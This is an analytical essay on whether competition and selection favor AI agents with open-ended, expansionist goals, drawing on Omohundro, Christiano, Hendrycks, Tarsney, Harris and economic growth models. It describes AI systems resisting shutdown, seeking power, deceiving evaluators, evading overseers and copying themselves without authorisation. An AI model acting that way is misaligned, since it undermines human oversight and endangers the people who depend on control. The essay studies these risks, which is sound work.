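# Does competition favor AI agents with open-ended goals?

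## The argument and its premises

An AI agent is a computer system that has a goal in the outside world, holds beliefs about that world, and acts in whatever way it expects to serve the goal. A long-standing worry is that such agents will gather money, computing power or influence whatever their goals are, because these help with almost any goal. Instrumental pressure is the reason an agent has to seek resources, power or survival as a means to something else. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, gives the example of a robot whose goal is to play good chess. The robot can't play chess when it is off, so it has a reason to stop people from turning it off, even if nobody programmed it to want to survive.

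The strength of the pressure depends on how much further resources would help. An agent booking one flight for under $400 needs a little money and an internet connection. Another billion dollars would hardly raise its chance of success, and pursuing it would take effort and create new risks. But for an agent told to make as much money as possible, every gain is both a success and a means to the next one. One hope, therefore, is that if most advanced AI systems have limited goals, most will have little reason to gather power.

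That hope concerns individual agents. Suppose a thousand agents do business with each other, and 990 of them want only enough to do their jobs, while ten put everything they earn into getting bigger. Even if the 990 behave exactly as their designers intended, the ten may end up running most of the economy because they kept growing after the others stopped. No agent changed its goals, but the makeup of the population changed because some types grew faster than others (or because people copied them faster), which is what "selection" means here.

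Stating the argument exactly requires four terms. An *open-ended goal* is one that an agent can always advance further with more resources, such as "earn as much as possible for the shareholders". A *satiable agent* stops seeking more resources once it holds a certain amount. For example, an agent might keep three days' worth of fuel for a hospital's generators and order no more when the tanks are full.

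An agent can have *bounded utility* without being satiable. Utility is a number for how satisfactory an outcome is to the agent, and bounded utility has an upper limit, which the agent may never reach. Suppose an agent's utility is 0.5 with one million dollars, 0.9 with nine million and 0.99 with ninety-nine million, and keeps approaching 1 without reaching it. This agent always wants more money, even though its utility is bounded.

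An *expansionist agent* is an AI agent or firm that keeps putting its gains into further growth, whatever its motive. A delivery company that spends each year's profit on more vans is expansionist whether its owner wants a huge company, fears the competition, or has never thought about doing anything else.

### Five premises and two conclusions

The argument then runs as follows.

1. Some of the agents or firms that people deploy are expansionist.
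2. Copying, imitation or reinvestment passes the expansionist disposition on.
3. The disposition brings faster growth, even after allowing for the risks that come with it.
4. Customers, rivals and law do not cancel the advantage.
5. The process has time to run.

Premise 1 can hold even if nearly every developer builds modest systems, as long as at least one does not. Premise 2 is needed because an advantage that disappears with the agent that has it changes nothing in the long run. The disposition can persist if an owner copies a profitable agent, if a competitor imitates it, or if the agent grows by reinvesting, in which case it needs no descendants.

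Premise 3 mentions risk because an agent that doubles its money in most years but loses everything in one bad year does not outgrow its competitors. Premise 4 covers resistance from other parties. Buyers may avoid an expansionist agent, competitors may band together against it, or a court may break it up. Premise 5 is needed because a small advantage takes many rounds to change how resources are divided, and a war or a new technology could interrupt the process first.

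One conclusion is that expansionists come to hold most resources. This concerns shares of the total, and a satiable agent's share can shrink while the amount it holds stays the same. The other conclusion is that satiable agents must seek power to protect themselves. If that is right, limited goals are much less useful as a safety measure, even in the agents that have them, because an agent that wants only a full fuel tank also has a reason to want guards, allies and reserves.

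Either conclusion could be true without the other. Expansionists could grow enormous and leave everyone else's property alone, or satiable agents could arm themselves early out of fear of expansionists who never become large. The conclusion about self-protection also requires that expansionists be able and willing to take what satiable agents depend on, and the five premises don't include this.

### Where the argument comes from

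The version of the argument that concerns populations is older than the best-known paper on single agents. In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a future in which beings who spend some of their resources on play, art and companionship compete with beings who spend everything on survival and reproduction. In this scenario, the second group gradually replaces the first. Bostrom argued that under some conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent this.

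Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* later described the general worry as an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world somewhere almost no one would have chosen. Assadi offers the rise of agriculture as a precedent. He argues that a world government, strong multilateral coordination, or a strong advantage for defenders over attackers could in principle stop the competitive pressure, and he finds it hard to see how anything could stop it without at least one of these.

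*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) considers a single agent, and its argument does not require a second one. Omohundro disputed the assumption that a system with a harmless goal will be harmless. He argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Goal-seeking systems will try to model their own workings and improve themselves, and self-improving systems will try to clarify their goals and write them down as utility functions. The chess robot that resists shutdown and acquires resources also comes from this work.

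In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano connected the argument about single agents with the argument about populations. The paper describes patterns that seek to expand their own influence, such as organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. Once such patterns appear in a large system, they tend to gain influence, and they can come to dominate the system unless competition or deliberate suppression holds them back.

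Christiano argued that training might produce AI systems that seek influence. Developers search over a vast number of possible policies (ways of behaving) and keep the ones that score well. A policy that seeks influence will score well, because doing well in training is a good way to obtain influence. Christiano did not claim to know how often this would happen. He was worried because many different goals lead to influence-seeking, while the intended goal is a narrow target. On the other hand, training modifies successful policies gradually, so a system might acquire roughly the right goals before it is clever enough to benefit from seeking influence. He thought the concern applied equally to a single computer and to an economy of interacting agents.

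In a comment on the original post, Carl Shulman restated the point in terms of selection. He argued that systems that try to increase in power and numbers tend to do so, and therefore become common unless people weed them out. Christiano agreed, and added that his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

A more recent related idea is the "deployment influence seeker" in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an AI system whose final goal is for developers to select it so that it has influence over the work AI does once deployed. An expansionist agent, in the sense used here, only has to keep growing and need not have such a goal.

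### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, gives the fullest statement of the argument from natural selection in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). His first premise is that evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior, and his second is that natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development. He concludes that the most influential future AI agents will probably be selfish.

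Hendrycks defines selfish behavior as behavior that helps an agent's own information spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mother is then ready to mate again sooner. The lions don't intend to spread their genes, but a gene for kindness to all cubs would become rarer as the killers' genes spread. Hendrycks grants that evolution sometimes produces cooperation, as it has among ants, but he argues that AI development is not such a case.

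Hendrycks uses three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin to argue that selection will operate on AI. The members of a population must differ, later members must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. He expects AI agents to meet all three. Different customers want different agents, developers build new versions from old ones or imitate a rival's, and agents that are more useful, or merely look more useful, are adopted more widely.

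Even so, selection would be a weak force if people tightly controlled which designs survived. Hendrycks argues that competition pushes them to loosen that control, and illustrates this with an openly speculative story. A company's AI produces advertisements from detailed instructions for a year. Seeing no problems, the company removes the checks and starts asking simply for "a new campaign". Later it gives the AI control of bank accounts and the authority to hire and fire. Companies that hold back lose out to those that don't. Some owners replace the rule "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law", and the agent with the looser rule does better because it has all the law-abiding agent's options plus some illegal ones. In the story, agents that deceive people, gain power or make themselves hard to switch off also tend to last.

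The process speeds up when AI systems help to design their successors. People then have less say over what the next generation is like, and many AI generations could pass within one human generation. Selfish agents also take control from their overseers, which leaves still more of the outcome to selection. Hendrycks argues that one conscientious developer cannot stop this, because somebody else will build less altruistic agents that will outcompete the altruistic ones. He allows that unprecedented global coordination could stop the process by ending the competition. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich have replied that the people who build and buy AI do the selecting themselves.

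Hendrycks's conclusion is about selfishness, which is a different trait from open-ended growth. He does discuss open-ended goals, but as a threat to human control. He contrasts the command "make this layout more efficient" with "find new ways to make money", where the owner may not know how the agent is making the money.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, defines selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. It counts an AI as selfish when it helps people develop more intelligent but less interpretable AIs, because people then have less control over what goes on inside them. An agent could do that while pursuing a limited goal. Conversely, a company that reinvests every dollar in making cheaper insulin is expansionist but may leave everybody better off. Premises 1 to 3 are about agents that never stop growing,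 and a reason to expect selfish agents is not by itself a reason to expect those.

### Do agents seek power by default?

The hope about limited goals rests on the premise that instrumental pressure exists. Some philosophers doubt the usual form of that claim. Gallow accepts that a few things are useful for nearly any goal but does not count power among them. Thorstad argues that the researchers who proved formal theorems about power-seeking in machine learning drew conclusions the theorems do not support. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, responds to both with a model that supports the claim in part and shows its limits.

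Tarsney represents an agent's future as a tree of choices and chance events that ends in outcomes. From any point in the tree, the agent can bring about certain probability distributions over outcomes, and it has more power where it can bring about a wider range of them. Because we don't know the agent's goals, he draws its utility function at random. He assumes only that no outcome is favored in advance and that any utility function is possible except one that is indifferent between all outcomes.

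Two results support the idea of default power-seeking. If one option leaves open everything that another does and more, such an agent is more likely to choose the wider option than the narrower one. If the wider option extends the possibilities in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1 and will accept some risk to get it. Money, energy and computing power come close to extending the possibilities in this way, though Tarsney admits that treating them as if they do requires considerable idealization. All the utilities in his model lie between 0 and 1, so a limit on how satisfied an agent can be does not by itself remove the incentive to seek power.

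Gallow has objected that a similar definition makes the usefulness of power nearly true by definition. Tarsney concedes that his results are elementary. He says the more serious difficulty is that one choice seldom preserves every option that another does, since most choices make some options available and rule out others. He proves that no complete ranking of situations by power could predict what an agent with unknown goals will do.

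The simple example behind the proof has two options, neither of which is simply more powerful than the other. There are ten possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving each of the others at 1/12. An agent that finds all but one of the outcomes acceptable prefers the first option, which guarantees it an acceptable outcome, while the second gives it only an 11/12 chance of one. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers the second option, which gives it a 1/4 chance of that outcome instead of 1/9.

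The first of these agents, which Tarsney calls "easy to please", is the closest thing in his paper to a satiable agent. It particularly wants power to protect itself against a few worst cases. Satiable agents would seek the same kind of power if the conclusion about self-protection were correct. Tarsney leaves open whether their seeking it would threaten anyone else. He points out that one agent's power does not always come at another's expense. For example, if a group of friends ordering pizza would all go along with anybody's suggestion, each of them has complete power over the toppings. But he thinks power must be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and will not defer to each other.

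His results predict most about agents with a real chance at absolute or nearly absolute power, which would tempt almost any of them. In a world of many agents, where even the strongest cannot hope for such power and trying to get it is dangerous, he thinks we may be able to predict relatively little about their behavior from the general usefulness of power. The argument from selection is about a world of many agents, but it does not need to predict how the typical agent will behave. Premise 1 requires only that a few agents be expansionist, and an agent can be expansionist simply because its owner told it to reinvest the profits.

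## Whether AI agents and firms evolve at all

The first three premises correspond closely to the conditions for selection that Hendrycks took from Lewontin: variation, inheritance and differing success.

*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* (2022) holds that computers cannot evolve into humans' successors unless they learn to replicate without any human help. This test is stricter than the three conditions, which do not rule out human help. Wheat has evolved in farmers' fields even though farmers sow it. Likewise, if people copy the agents that make money and delete the others, selection is taking place, although what it favors depends heavily on what people want.

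### Measuring selection

A population can meet all three conditions and still hardly change if selection is too weak. The Price equation measures how much a trait spreads from one round to the next. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Kenneth Harris (2026) derives it as the sum of two terms.

Call the value of the trait z. Here z is 1 for an expansionist agent and 0 for a satiable one, so the average of z is the fraction of agents that are expansionist. Let w be an agent's relative success, which is the number of copies it leaves divided by the average number per agent. Let z′ be the average value of the trait among an agent's copies. Then:

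change in average z = Cov(w, z) + average of [w × (z′ − z)]

The first term is the covariance between success and the trait. It is positive if expansionists leave more copies than average, and zero if they leave the average number. The second term measures how copies differ from their originals in the trait. If every copy matches its original, z′ equals z and the term is zero.

Suppose 10 agents out of 100 are expansionist. In each round a satiable agent leaves one copy and an expansionist leaves 1.5 on average, so the next round has 105 agents, 15 of them copied from expansionists. With perfect copying, the expansionist share rises from 10% to 14.3%, and the first term is 0.043. Now suppose one in five copies of an expansionist is satiable, perhaps because a new owner adds a spending limit. Then only 12 of the 105 agents are expansionist, or 11.4%. The second term is −0.029, which cancels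 two-thirds of the gain.

If these rates persist, the expansionist share climbs to 40% and stays there, because the losses in copying then equal the gains from faster growth. If more than a third of the copies lost the trait, expansionists would die out, even though each leaves 50% more copies than a satiable agent. So premise 2 is a matter of degree, because the disposition has to pass on often enough for the growth advantage to outweigh the losses.

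The equation also works if we count dollars instead of agents. An agent's success is then the factor by which its holdings grow in a year, and its "copy" is the same agent a year later. The second term measures changes of policy, such as a new chief executive's decision to start paying out the profits.

### What AI agents inherit

An AI agent can inherit its behavior in several ways. One is through a copy of its model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and this copy can be exact. Rainey (2023) points out in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* that AI devices need only transfer algorithms from one device to another to reproduce. The developer decides how many copies to run, unless it has published the weights, in which case anyone with suitable hardware can run more.

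A model's weights hold its skills and the habits it learned in training. They don't necessarily determine whether an agent is expansionist, because the same model can manage a hospital's fuel tanks for one customer and a fast-growing investment fund for another. The difference can lie entirely in the agent's prompt (the written instructions it receives) or its memory (the notes it keeps between tasks). Anyone can copy an instruction such as "Reinvest all profits" perfectly, and anyone with access can delete it. It may also produce different behavior when the owner moves the agent to a new model.

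Owners mostly decide what an agent's prompt contains. But *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the large AI companies are investing heavily in agents that revise their own prompts, memory and even weights. It also reports that most of these self-improvement loops soon level off.

Training recipes are passed on less exactly. A recipe is the combination of data, model design and training procedure that produces a model, so a team that applies a published method to its own data will get a different model. But recipes also spread between developers that have nothing else in common. When one team publishes a useful idea, other teams can adopt it at once. Eric Drexler (2026), in *The Resource Frame*, contrasts this with biology, where bats could never copy the wings that birds had evolved.

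Researchers choose how a model is trained, but not everything in its training data. *Instrumental succession* (2026) compares pre-training, when a language model learns from a huge body of text, to inheriting characteristics that a parent acquired during its life. Common words and phrases appear often in the text and so become part of the model. Drexler notes that the text also contains many examples of people pursuing power and resources, and that models learn those patterns too. A new model could therefore acquire an expansionist habit that no developer asked for.

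### Whether firms copy well enough

A firm's routines are its ways of hiring, pricing and investing, and much of the knowledge of them is in the heads of its staff. Managers decide which routines to keep. A competitor can try to imitate the routines but may see only their results. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, argues that firms copy themselves too poorly to evolve. He was answering the claim that selection pressure exists wherever resources are limited and competitors can pass on their characteristics, and he asked how much pressure there is.

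DNA copies itself with about one error per hundred million letters per generation, so a useful gene can keep spreading for a very long time. Yudkowsky calculates that a gene with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread through a population, after which another gene that depends on it can begin to spread. Companies occasionally spin off new companies, but they can't copy their chief executives to run them. If a company's descendants hardly resemble it after four generations, the effects of selection are mostly lost by then.

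Yudkowsky accepts that incompetent firms go bankrupt, so the firms we observe tend to be more competent than those that failed. He compares this to how we are less likely to see stars that explode soon after they form, though longer-lived stars do not pass their longevity on to later stars. He thinks the complicated features of successful companies exist mainly because people thought of them, and that bankruptcy contributes only a little more.

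Unlike firms, AI agents can copy themselves exactly, because their weights and prompts are digital. But exact copying can also prevent evolution. In the same essay, Yudkowsky considers microscopic machines that build copies of themselves from encrypted instructions, where a single error would scramble the whole text. Such machines would inherit perfectly but hardly evolve, because there would be almost no differences among them for selection to act on. Selection would likewise have little to act on among a million identical copies of one agent run by a single company. It can still act on the differences between that agent and other companies' agents, and people create new differences whenever they write a prompt or train a model.

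A reader's comment beneath the essay matters more to the argument about growth. It points out that Yudkowsky's conditions are needed to build complex adaptations, such as an eye, but that some important changes are much simpler. The commenter imagines self-copying machines with a separate circuit that controls when they stop copying. If an error leaves one machine's offspring without a working circuit, they keep multiplying, so a single step of selection is enough to produce a disaster.

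Reinvesting profits is that kind of trait. It is simple, people thought of it long ago, and nothing has to evolve for a firm to adopt it. Firms that reinvest their profits can come to hold more of the money than firms that pay them out within one generation of firms, provided each firm keeps its policy long enough. Yudkowsky's argument gives a good reason to doubt that competition will produce better and better mechanisms for growth inside firms, but a much weaker reason to doubt that firms already committed to growth will outgrow the rest.

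### Drexler's objection

Drexler's main objection is that selection in machine learning does not target the survival of particular systems. In nature, he argues, selection acts on whole organisms. An animal that fails to keep itself alive leaves no descendants, so all animal abilities evolved alongside self-preservation. In machine learning, training keeps the parameters that reduce errors on a task, and researchers keep the model designs and procedures that work well.

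He adds that the "system" may not even be one thing. An application might use each of dozens of models only briefly, and many instances of a system may share updates based on what all of them have encountered. Knowledge persists in such an arrangement without any individual needing to preserve itself. Even a model that learns by playing a game repeatedly has a goal that somebody else specified, and training it to win need not make it want to play.

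*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) reaches a similar view from the biology of motivation. An animal that tastes something bitter spits it out, and the unpleasant taste stands in for the death that poisonous berries would otherwise have caused. Heylighen argues that evolution has built many such stand-ins into living things, all serving survival, growth and reproduction. Language models have no body to maintain, and he concludes that they take their goals from users' prompts and have no drive of their own to dominate or compete for resources.

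These are good reasons not to expect every capable model to be expansionist, but premise 1 requires only a few to be. Their open-ended goals could come from the prompts that Heylighen mentions. Drexler himself lists profit maximization by AI systems or companies as one way self-preserving or goal-directed behavior could still arise.

He also argues that the burden of proof is lopsided, because those who fear autonomous AI must show that every sufficiently capable system becomes dangerous, while he only has to show that some designs stay under control. That may be fair against a claim about all capable systems, but it is the wrong comparison for the argument about populations, because that argument already includes the premise that most designs stay modest.

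Selection does act on whole agents after training. A company that renews its contract for one agent and cancels another is choosing between complete systems based on what they did. Drexler accepts that these pressures exist and thinks they favor whatever people find useful or pleasing. His objection is therefore a reason to think training is less likely to produce expansionist agents by accident, but it leaves open what happens to those that someone makes on purpose.

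### Harris's model of self-designing AI

Harris's model of evolution covers AI systems that design their own successors. Mutations in DNA are mostly small and random, and a later mutation can undo an earlier one. An AI, however, may deliberately design a successor very different from itself, and its line of descent is unlikely to return to an earlier design. Harris therefore represents evolution as a tree of programs that branches endlessly in one direction. Each program has a probability of proposing each of its possible successors.

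People cannot choose what a program proposes, but they decide how much computing power its successors get. That amount is the program's "fitness", so a program with fitness 2 gets twice as much for its successors as one with fitness 1.

Harris shows that fitness need not rise over time, even when people reward the better programs. Suppose that each program proposes exactly one successor, which is a little worse than itself. People then have no alternative to choose, so fitness can fall to zero. In the Price equation, inheritance is so unfaithful that the second term outweighs the first.

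A program's long-run success depends on how good its descendants are at producing good descendants. Harris measures this with the *lineage exponent*, which is the geometric mean of the descendants' average fitness in each generation, taken over a very long run of generations. The geometric mean is the constant growth factor that would give the same total growth.

Suppose program A has fitness 3, but all its descendants have fitness 1. Program B has fitness 1, and all its descendants have fitness 2. A does better at first, but after ten generations one unit of A has become 3 units and one unit of B has become 512. A's lineage exponent is 1 and B's is 2, so B's descendants take over the population. An expansionist agent that grows quickly but designs cautious successors would be in A's position.

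Biology has a version of this effect called "survival of the flattest". A very fit type of organism can lose to a less fit one if most mutations ruin the first but barely harm the second. Harris cites experiments with viruses that support this.

He then shows that fitness is guaranteed to rise if it has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which goes on producing identical copies forever. Average fitness then converges to the highest value that any line of descent can reach or approach, and nearly all the running programs end up close to that value.

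Suppose, for example, that the limit on fitness is 2 and each copy has a 10% chance of being locked. Even if every unlocked program has fitness 2, only 90% of its offspring remain unlocked, so the unlocked part of the population grows by a factor of at most 1.8 per generation. A locked line with fitness 1.95 grows by a factor of 1.95 per generation and eventually outgrows the unlocked part. A line with fitness 1.99 may later appear and outgrow that one. Good designs can no longer disappear through bad successors, so the population's fitness approaches 2.

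If the guarantee is weaker, and every program has only some chance of producing a successor at least as fit as itself, average fitness can rise and fall indefinitely. If fitness has no upper limit, a large part of the population may remain unfit even with locked copies.

"Bounded fitness" in this result means that there is a limit to the computing power people will give any program's successors. This differs from bounded utility, which concerns the program's goals. A program with an open-ended goal can have bounded fitness because people limit its computing power, and a satiable program can have the highest fitness in the population if people find it the most useful. The theorem predicts convergence on whatever gets a program the most computing power, so it does not support the idea that agents become greedier over time.

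That can include things people reward by mistake. Harris considers a case in which real ability and the ability to deceive evaluators each add to fitness, and neither affects how the other is inherited. Under the locking condition and with bounded fitness, the population ends up with as much of both as it can reach. He suggests that objective tests might reduce selection for deceiving people, though programs could still find ways to cheat the tests. His model leaves out communication and strategy among AI systems and assumes that people remain in charge of the computers.

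### Evolvable AI

The assumption about who controls the computers is central to a dispute among biologists, AI researchers and philosophers. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can undergo Darwinian evolution. They think such systems may soon emerge from current trends, including agents that deploy themselves and AI that writes code for other software.

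They distinguish two scenarios. In a "breeder" scenario, people set the standard of success and control reproduction, as they do in Harris's model. In an "ecosystem" scenario, systems reproduce in an open environment, and those best at spreading become more common. They cite decades of experiments with evolving computer programs to argue that the second scenario reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. They propose that replication be controlled and that regulators treat variants of a model as genetic material. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, in its account of the work, adds that AI could pass on acquired traits and improve itself by design, without relying on chance mutations.

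In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Maarten Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but thinks the danger is further off. In his view, AI already meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but the more people direct the process with foresight, the less it resembles the evolution that made animals selfish. He uses domestication to develop this comparison.

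Müller and colleagues argue in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that breeding can go wrong even while people control it. As AI systems become more complex, people will have to judge them by what they do, and no amount of observation is likely to reveal a very rare catastrophic failure. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which models broke into computers to make unauthorized copies. They concede that these abilities did not arise through evolution. But a system that can copy itself could begin to evolve outside human control if its copies varied and some spread faster.

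So far, the evidence for evolution of the second kind comes mainly from simple digital organisms and from AI systems that have some of the necessary abilities. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose a way for regulators to measure the distinction, by testing the whole system around a model for replication, heredity, variation and selection. The argument about expansionist agents does not depend on the results of such tests, because it can hold even under complete human control if the people in control keep choosing growth.

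### Selection acts on behavior

When people judge an agent by what it does, they reward its behavior, not the goal behind it. Markets that reward low prices and investments that pay off do the same. This matters for claims about open-ended goals.

Suppose two agents run chains of warehouses. Each starts with $1 million and grows by 20% a year. One agent wants its chain to be as large as possible. The other is satiable: its owner has told it to build the chain up to $100 million and then stop. For 25 years, both reinvest at the same rate and make the same purchases. If z in the Price equation now stands for having an open-ended goal, its covariance with success within this pair is zero over that period. Both agents may outgrow a third company that pays out its profits, but the open-ended goal doesn't contribute to that advantage.

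The satiable agent reaches its target in the twenty-sixth year and stops, unless its owner has raised the target. An owner who wants unlimited growth can keep raising it.

An open-ended goal might make a difference sooner. An agent that wants growth for its own sake could search for opportunities outside its instructions, or talk its owner out of taking a dividend. It could also grow more slowly than the satiable agent, for example by pursuing unprofitable expansions or alarming customers. Selection favors the open-ended goal only to the extent that it produces more growth than a satiable agent would if told to grow.

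## How a small growth advantage compounds

Suppose expansionist agents hold E dollars and satiable agents hold S dollars. Each year the first sum grows by a factor a and the second by a factor b, where a factor of 1.3 means 30% growth. A year later the two groups hold aE and bS, so the ratio between their holdings has gone from E/S to (a/b) × E/S. The same thing happens every year, so after t years:

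ratio = (E/S) × (a/b)^t

The two groups have equal resources when the ratio reaches 1. If expansionists start with 1% of all resources, the ratio starts at 1/99 and has to grow 99-fold. If expansionists grow 30% a year and the others grow 10%, a/b is 1.3/1.1, or about 1.18, and reaching equality takes about 27.5 years. If expansionists grow 12% a year instead, a/b is about 1.018, and it takes about 255 years.

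| Expansionists' growth | Others' growth | Years from 1% to 10% of resources | Years to 50% | Years to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 14 | 27.5 | 55 |
| 20% | 10% | 28 | 53 | 106 |
| 12% | 10% | 133 | 255 | 510 |
| 20% | 0% | 13 | 25 | 50 |

The starting share matters much less than the gap in growth rates. If expansionists grow at 30% and others at 10%, starting with 0.01% of resources instead of 1% only doubles the time they need to reach half. This helps premise 1, which requires only a few expansionists. Premise 5, that the process has time to run, is hard to believe when the gap is small. For expansionists to hold half of all resources today, a two-point advantage would have had to start in about 1771 and never lapse.

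An agent's growth rate is its return on what it owns multiplied by its reinvestment rate, the fraction of its gains that it puts back into growth. Suppose two companies both earn 20% a year. One reinvests everything and grows by 20%, while the other pays half its profits to its owners and grows by 10%. But a company that earns 25% and reinvests half grows by 12.5%, faster than one that earns 12% and reinvests everything. Premise 3 can therefore fail if the company that reinvests less earns a high enough return.

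### Share and level

In the last row of the table, the satiable agents, who start with 99% of all resources, stop growing. Suppose they own $99 million and the expansionists own $1 million. After 25 years the expansionists have caught up, and after 50 they own about $9 billion. By then the satiable agents' *share* (their fraction of all resources) has fallen to about 1%, although their *level* (the absolute amount they hold) is still $99 million. In the first row, their level rises nearly fourteenfold by the time their share has fallen to half.

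Whether losing share harms an agent depends on what it needs. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay about who would own the economy after full automation, Trammell and Patel imagine enormously rich people bidding up the price of the world's most beautiful beach but having no use for the million or so family homes around Kansas City. An agent that needs only one of those homes could lose almost all of its share without being harmed.

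A hospital that buys diesel for its generators is less safe. If expansionists want the same diesel and the price quadruples, the hospital's fuel budget buys only a quarter as much, even though it is the same number of dollars. A full tank or a long-term supply contract would protect the hospital better than cash.

Political influence also depends on relative spending, at least where money buys it. A $100,000 campaign against a new power line may succeed if supporters of the line spend $10,000 and fail if they spend $10 million. Trammell and Patel note that highly concentrated ownership of capital would concentrate political and military power to a worrying degree, even if it did little to widen the income gap.

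Force is the most serious case. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers whether the country that leads in AI could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning the ability to dominate the world completely, through economic growth alone. It would not have to attack anyone or break any international norm to get there. Forethought presents the idea as speculative and sets aside whether other countries would intervene militarily to stop it. If the idea is right, the other countries would be in danger before their level had fallen, and it would fall only if the leader then used its advantage against them.

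### Patience without ambition

An agent can end up with everything without wanting to be large. At the end of *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Ramsey (1928) conjectured that a society in which some people care more about the future than others would divide into two classes, with the thrifty having all they could want and everyone else living at subsistence level.

Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, modeled households that live forever, earn wages and cannot borrow against future wages. In the long-run steady state, the most patient household owns all the capital.

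Suppose one household values satisfaction next year at 96% of the same satisfaction now, and another values it at 95%. The first gains from saving more whenever 0.96 × (1 + the return) is greater than 1, so it needs a return above about 4.2%. The second needs about 5.3%. While capital is scarce and earns 8%, both save. As they accumulate capital, the return falls. At 5%, the second household has started spending its savings while the first is still adding to its own. The return settles at about 4.2%, where the first household owns all the capital and the second lives on its wages.

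Neither household values wealth for its own sake or wants to outdo the other, and the winner stops accumulating when the return reaches 4.2%. So removing open-ended goals from a population would not by itself prevent concentration if its members still differed in patience, even by one percentage point.

The impatient household chooses to spend its capital, so both the amount it holds and its share of the total fall, whereas the hospital with its full tank loses only share. A satiable agent that spends only what its capital earns would not lose capital this way.

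Becker's result depends on the details of the economy. Takashi Hayashi writes that if the interest rate never fell, the patient households' wealth would grow without limit while the others' wealth shrank toward nothing or bare subsistence. *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* (Bouché and Pakhnin, 2025), however, adds a steady arrival of new households that own nothing. Less patient households may then keep some of the capital, depending on conditions. Public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy for capital can each move the economy from Becker's outcome to this one.

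### Diminishing returns and finite inputs

The formula assumes constant growth rates, but growth itself can lower them. A worker who already has two hammers gets little use out of a third. When rich people accumulate more tools than workers can use, the return on tools falls and wages rise. Trammell and Patel argue that this effect has historically been strong enough to stop accumulation alone from making incomes ever more unequal. They dispute the economist Thomas Piketty's account of the past but think he is probably right about the future.

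Their reason is that the correction depends on a shortage of human labor. If machines could do all the work, a new robot would be useful without a human worker, and nearly all income would go to the owners of capital. Trammell and Patel expect most wealth to end up with those who start out richest, save the most, take the right amount of risk, and can bind themselves and their heirs to keep doing so.

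They also expect large investors to keep earning higher returns than small ones, because large investors can pay for better advice and buy into private companies. Piketty found this pattern among American university endowments between 1980 and 2010. In the formula, a would then rise with E, and the expansionists would catch up sooner than the table suggests.

One of the questions in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) is how fast equipment wears out, which is easy to overlook in a discussion of compounding. If a company's computers lose a third of their value each year, it has to spend that much on replacements before it grows at all.

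Finite inputs set another limit. In the 255-year example, even the slower group's holdings grow about 36-billion-fold, which is hard to imagine in any economy that needs land, metal and energy. Trammell and Patel estimate that about 5% of income now goes to owners of natural resources. They think this share may stay low for a long time, but would presumably reach 100% if solar panels and robot factories came close to filling the world.

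Once the total cannot grow, an expansionist can gain only what someone else loses. Suppose the $100 million in the earlier example were all land. If the satiable agents owned 99% of it and refused to sell, the expansionists would stay at 1% no matter how much they reinvested, unless they took the land by force or changed the law.

### Why old fortunes do not own everything

Patel put the selection argument to Trammell and another economist, Alex Imas, on his podcast in June 2026. He argued that a couple of agents that save heavily and always want more would eventually shape the whole economy. Trammell agreed that a person who always wants more capital will save more than one who doesn't, and so end up with most of the wealth.

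Imas answered that the great industrialists accumulated fortunes largely to be admired, then spent them on things like libraries, and that death ended their accumulation. He added that if most people had all the capital they wanted, returns would fall and the rich would have more reason to consume. He accepted Patel's conclusion for people who want to accumulate wealth for its own sake, but thought that preference unusual. Trammell replied that such people have existed and still do. He attributed their failure to take over to "dissipation shocks", in which their children squandered the money or their foundations spent it.

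The formula can be used to estimate how large these shocks have to be. Growing at 12% a year instead of 10% multiplies the ratio by 1.7 over thirty years, so an heir who wastes 42% of the fortune cancels a generation's advantage. Growing at 30% instead of 10% multiplies it by about 150 over the same period, and the heir would have to waste more than 99%. Careless heirs are therefore a good explanation of why small advantages have not compounded for centuries, but they would do little to stop a large advantage from compounding.

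Another reason, Patel suggested, is that families struggled even to keep pace with the economy before index funds existed. Most of the value created now comes from a small part of the economy of a century ago, and a fortune invested in the rest would have stagnated.

### The record of firms

A firm's size matters to the table if its growth rate changes as it gets bigger. Evans (1987), in *The Relationship between Firm Growth, Size, and Age*, found that in 100 American manufacturing industries, growth slowed as firms got larger, though by less and less. Growth also slowed as firms got older, while their risk of failure fell.

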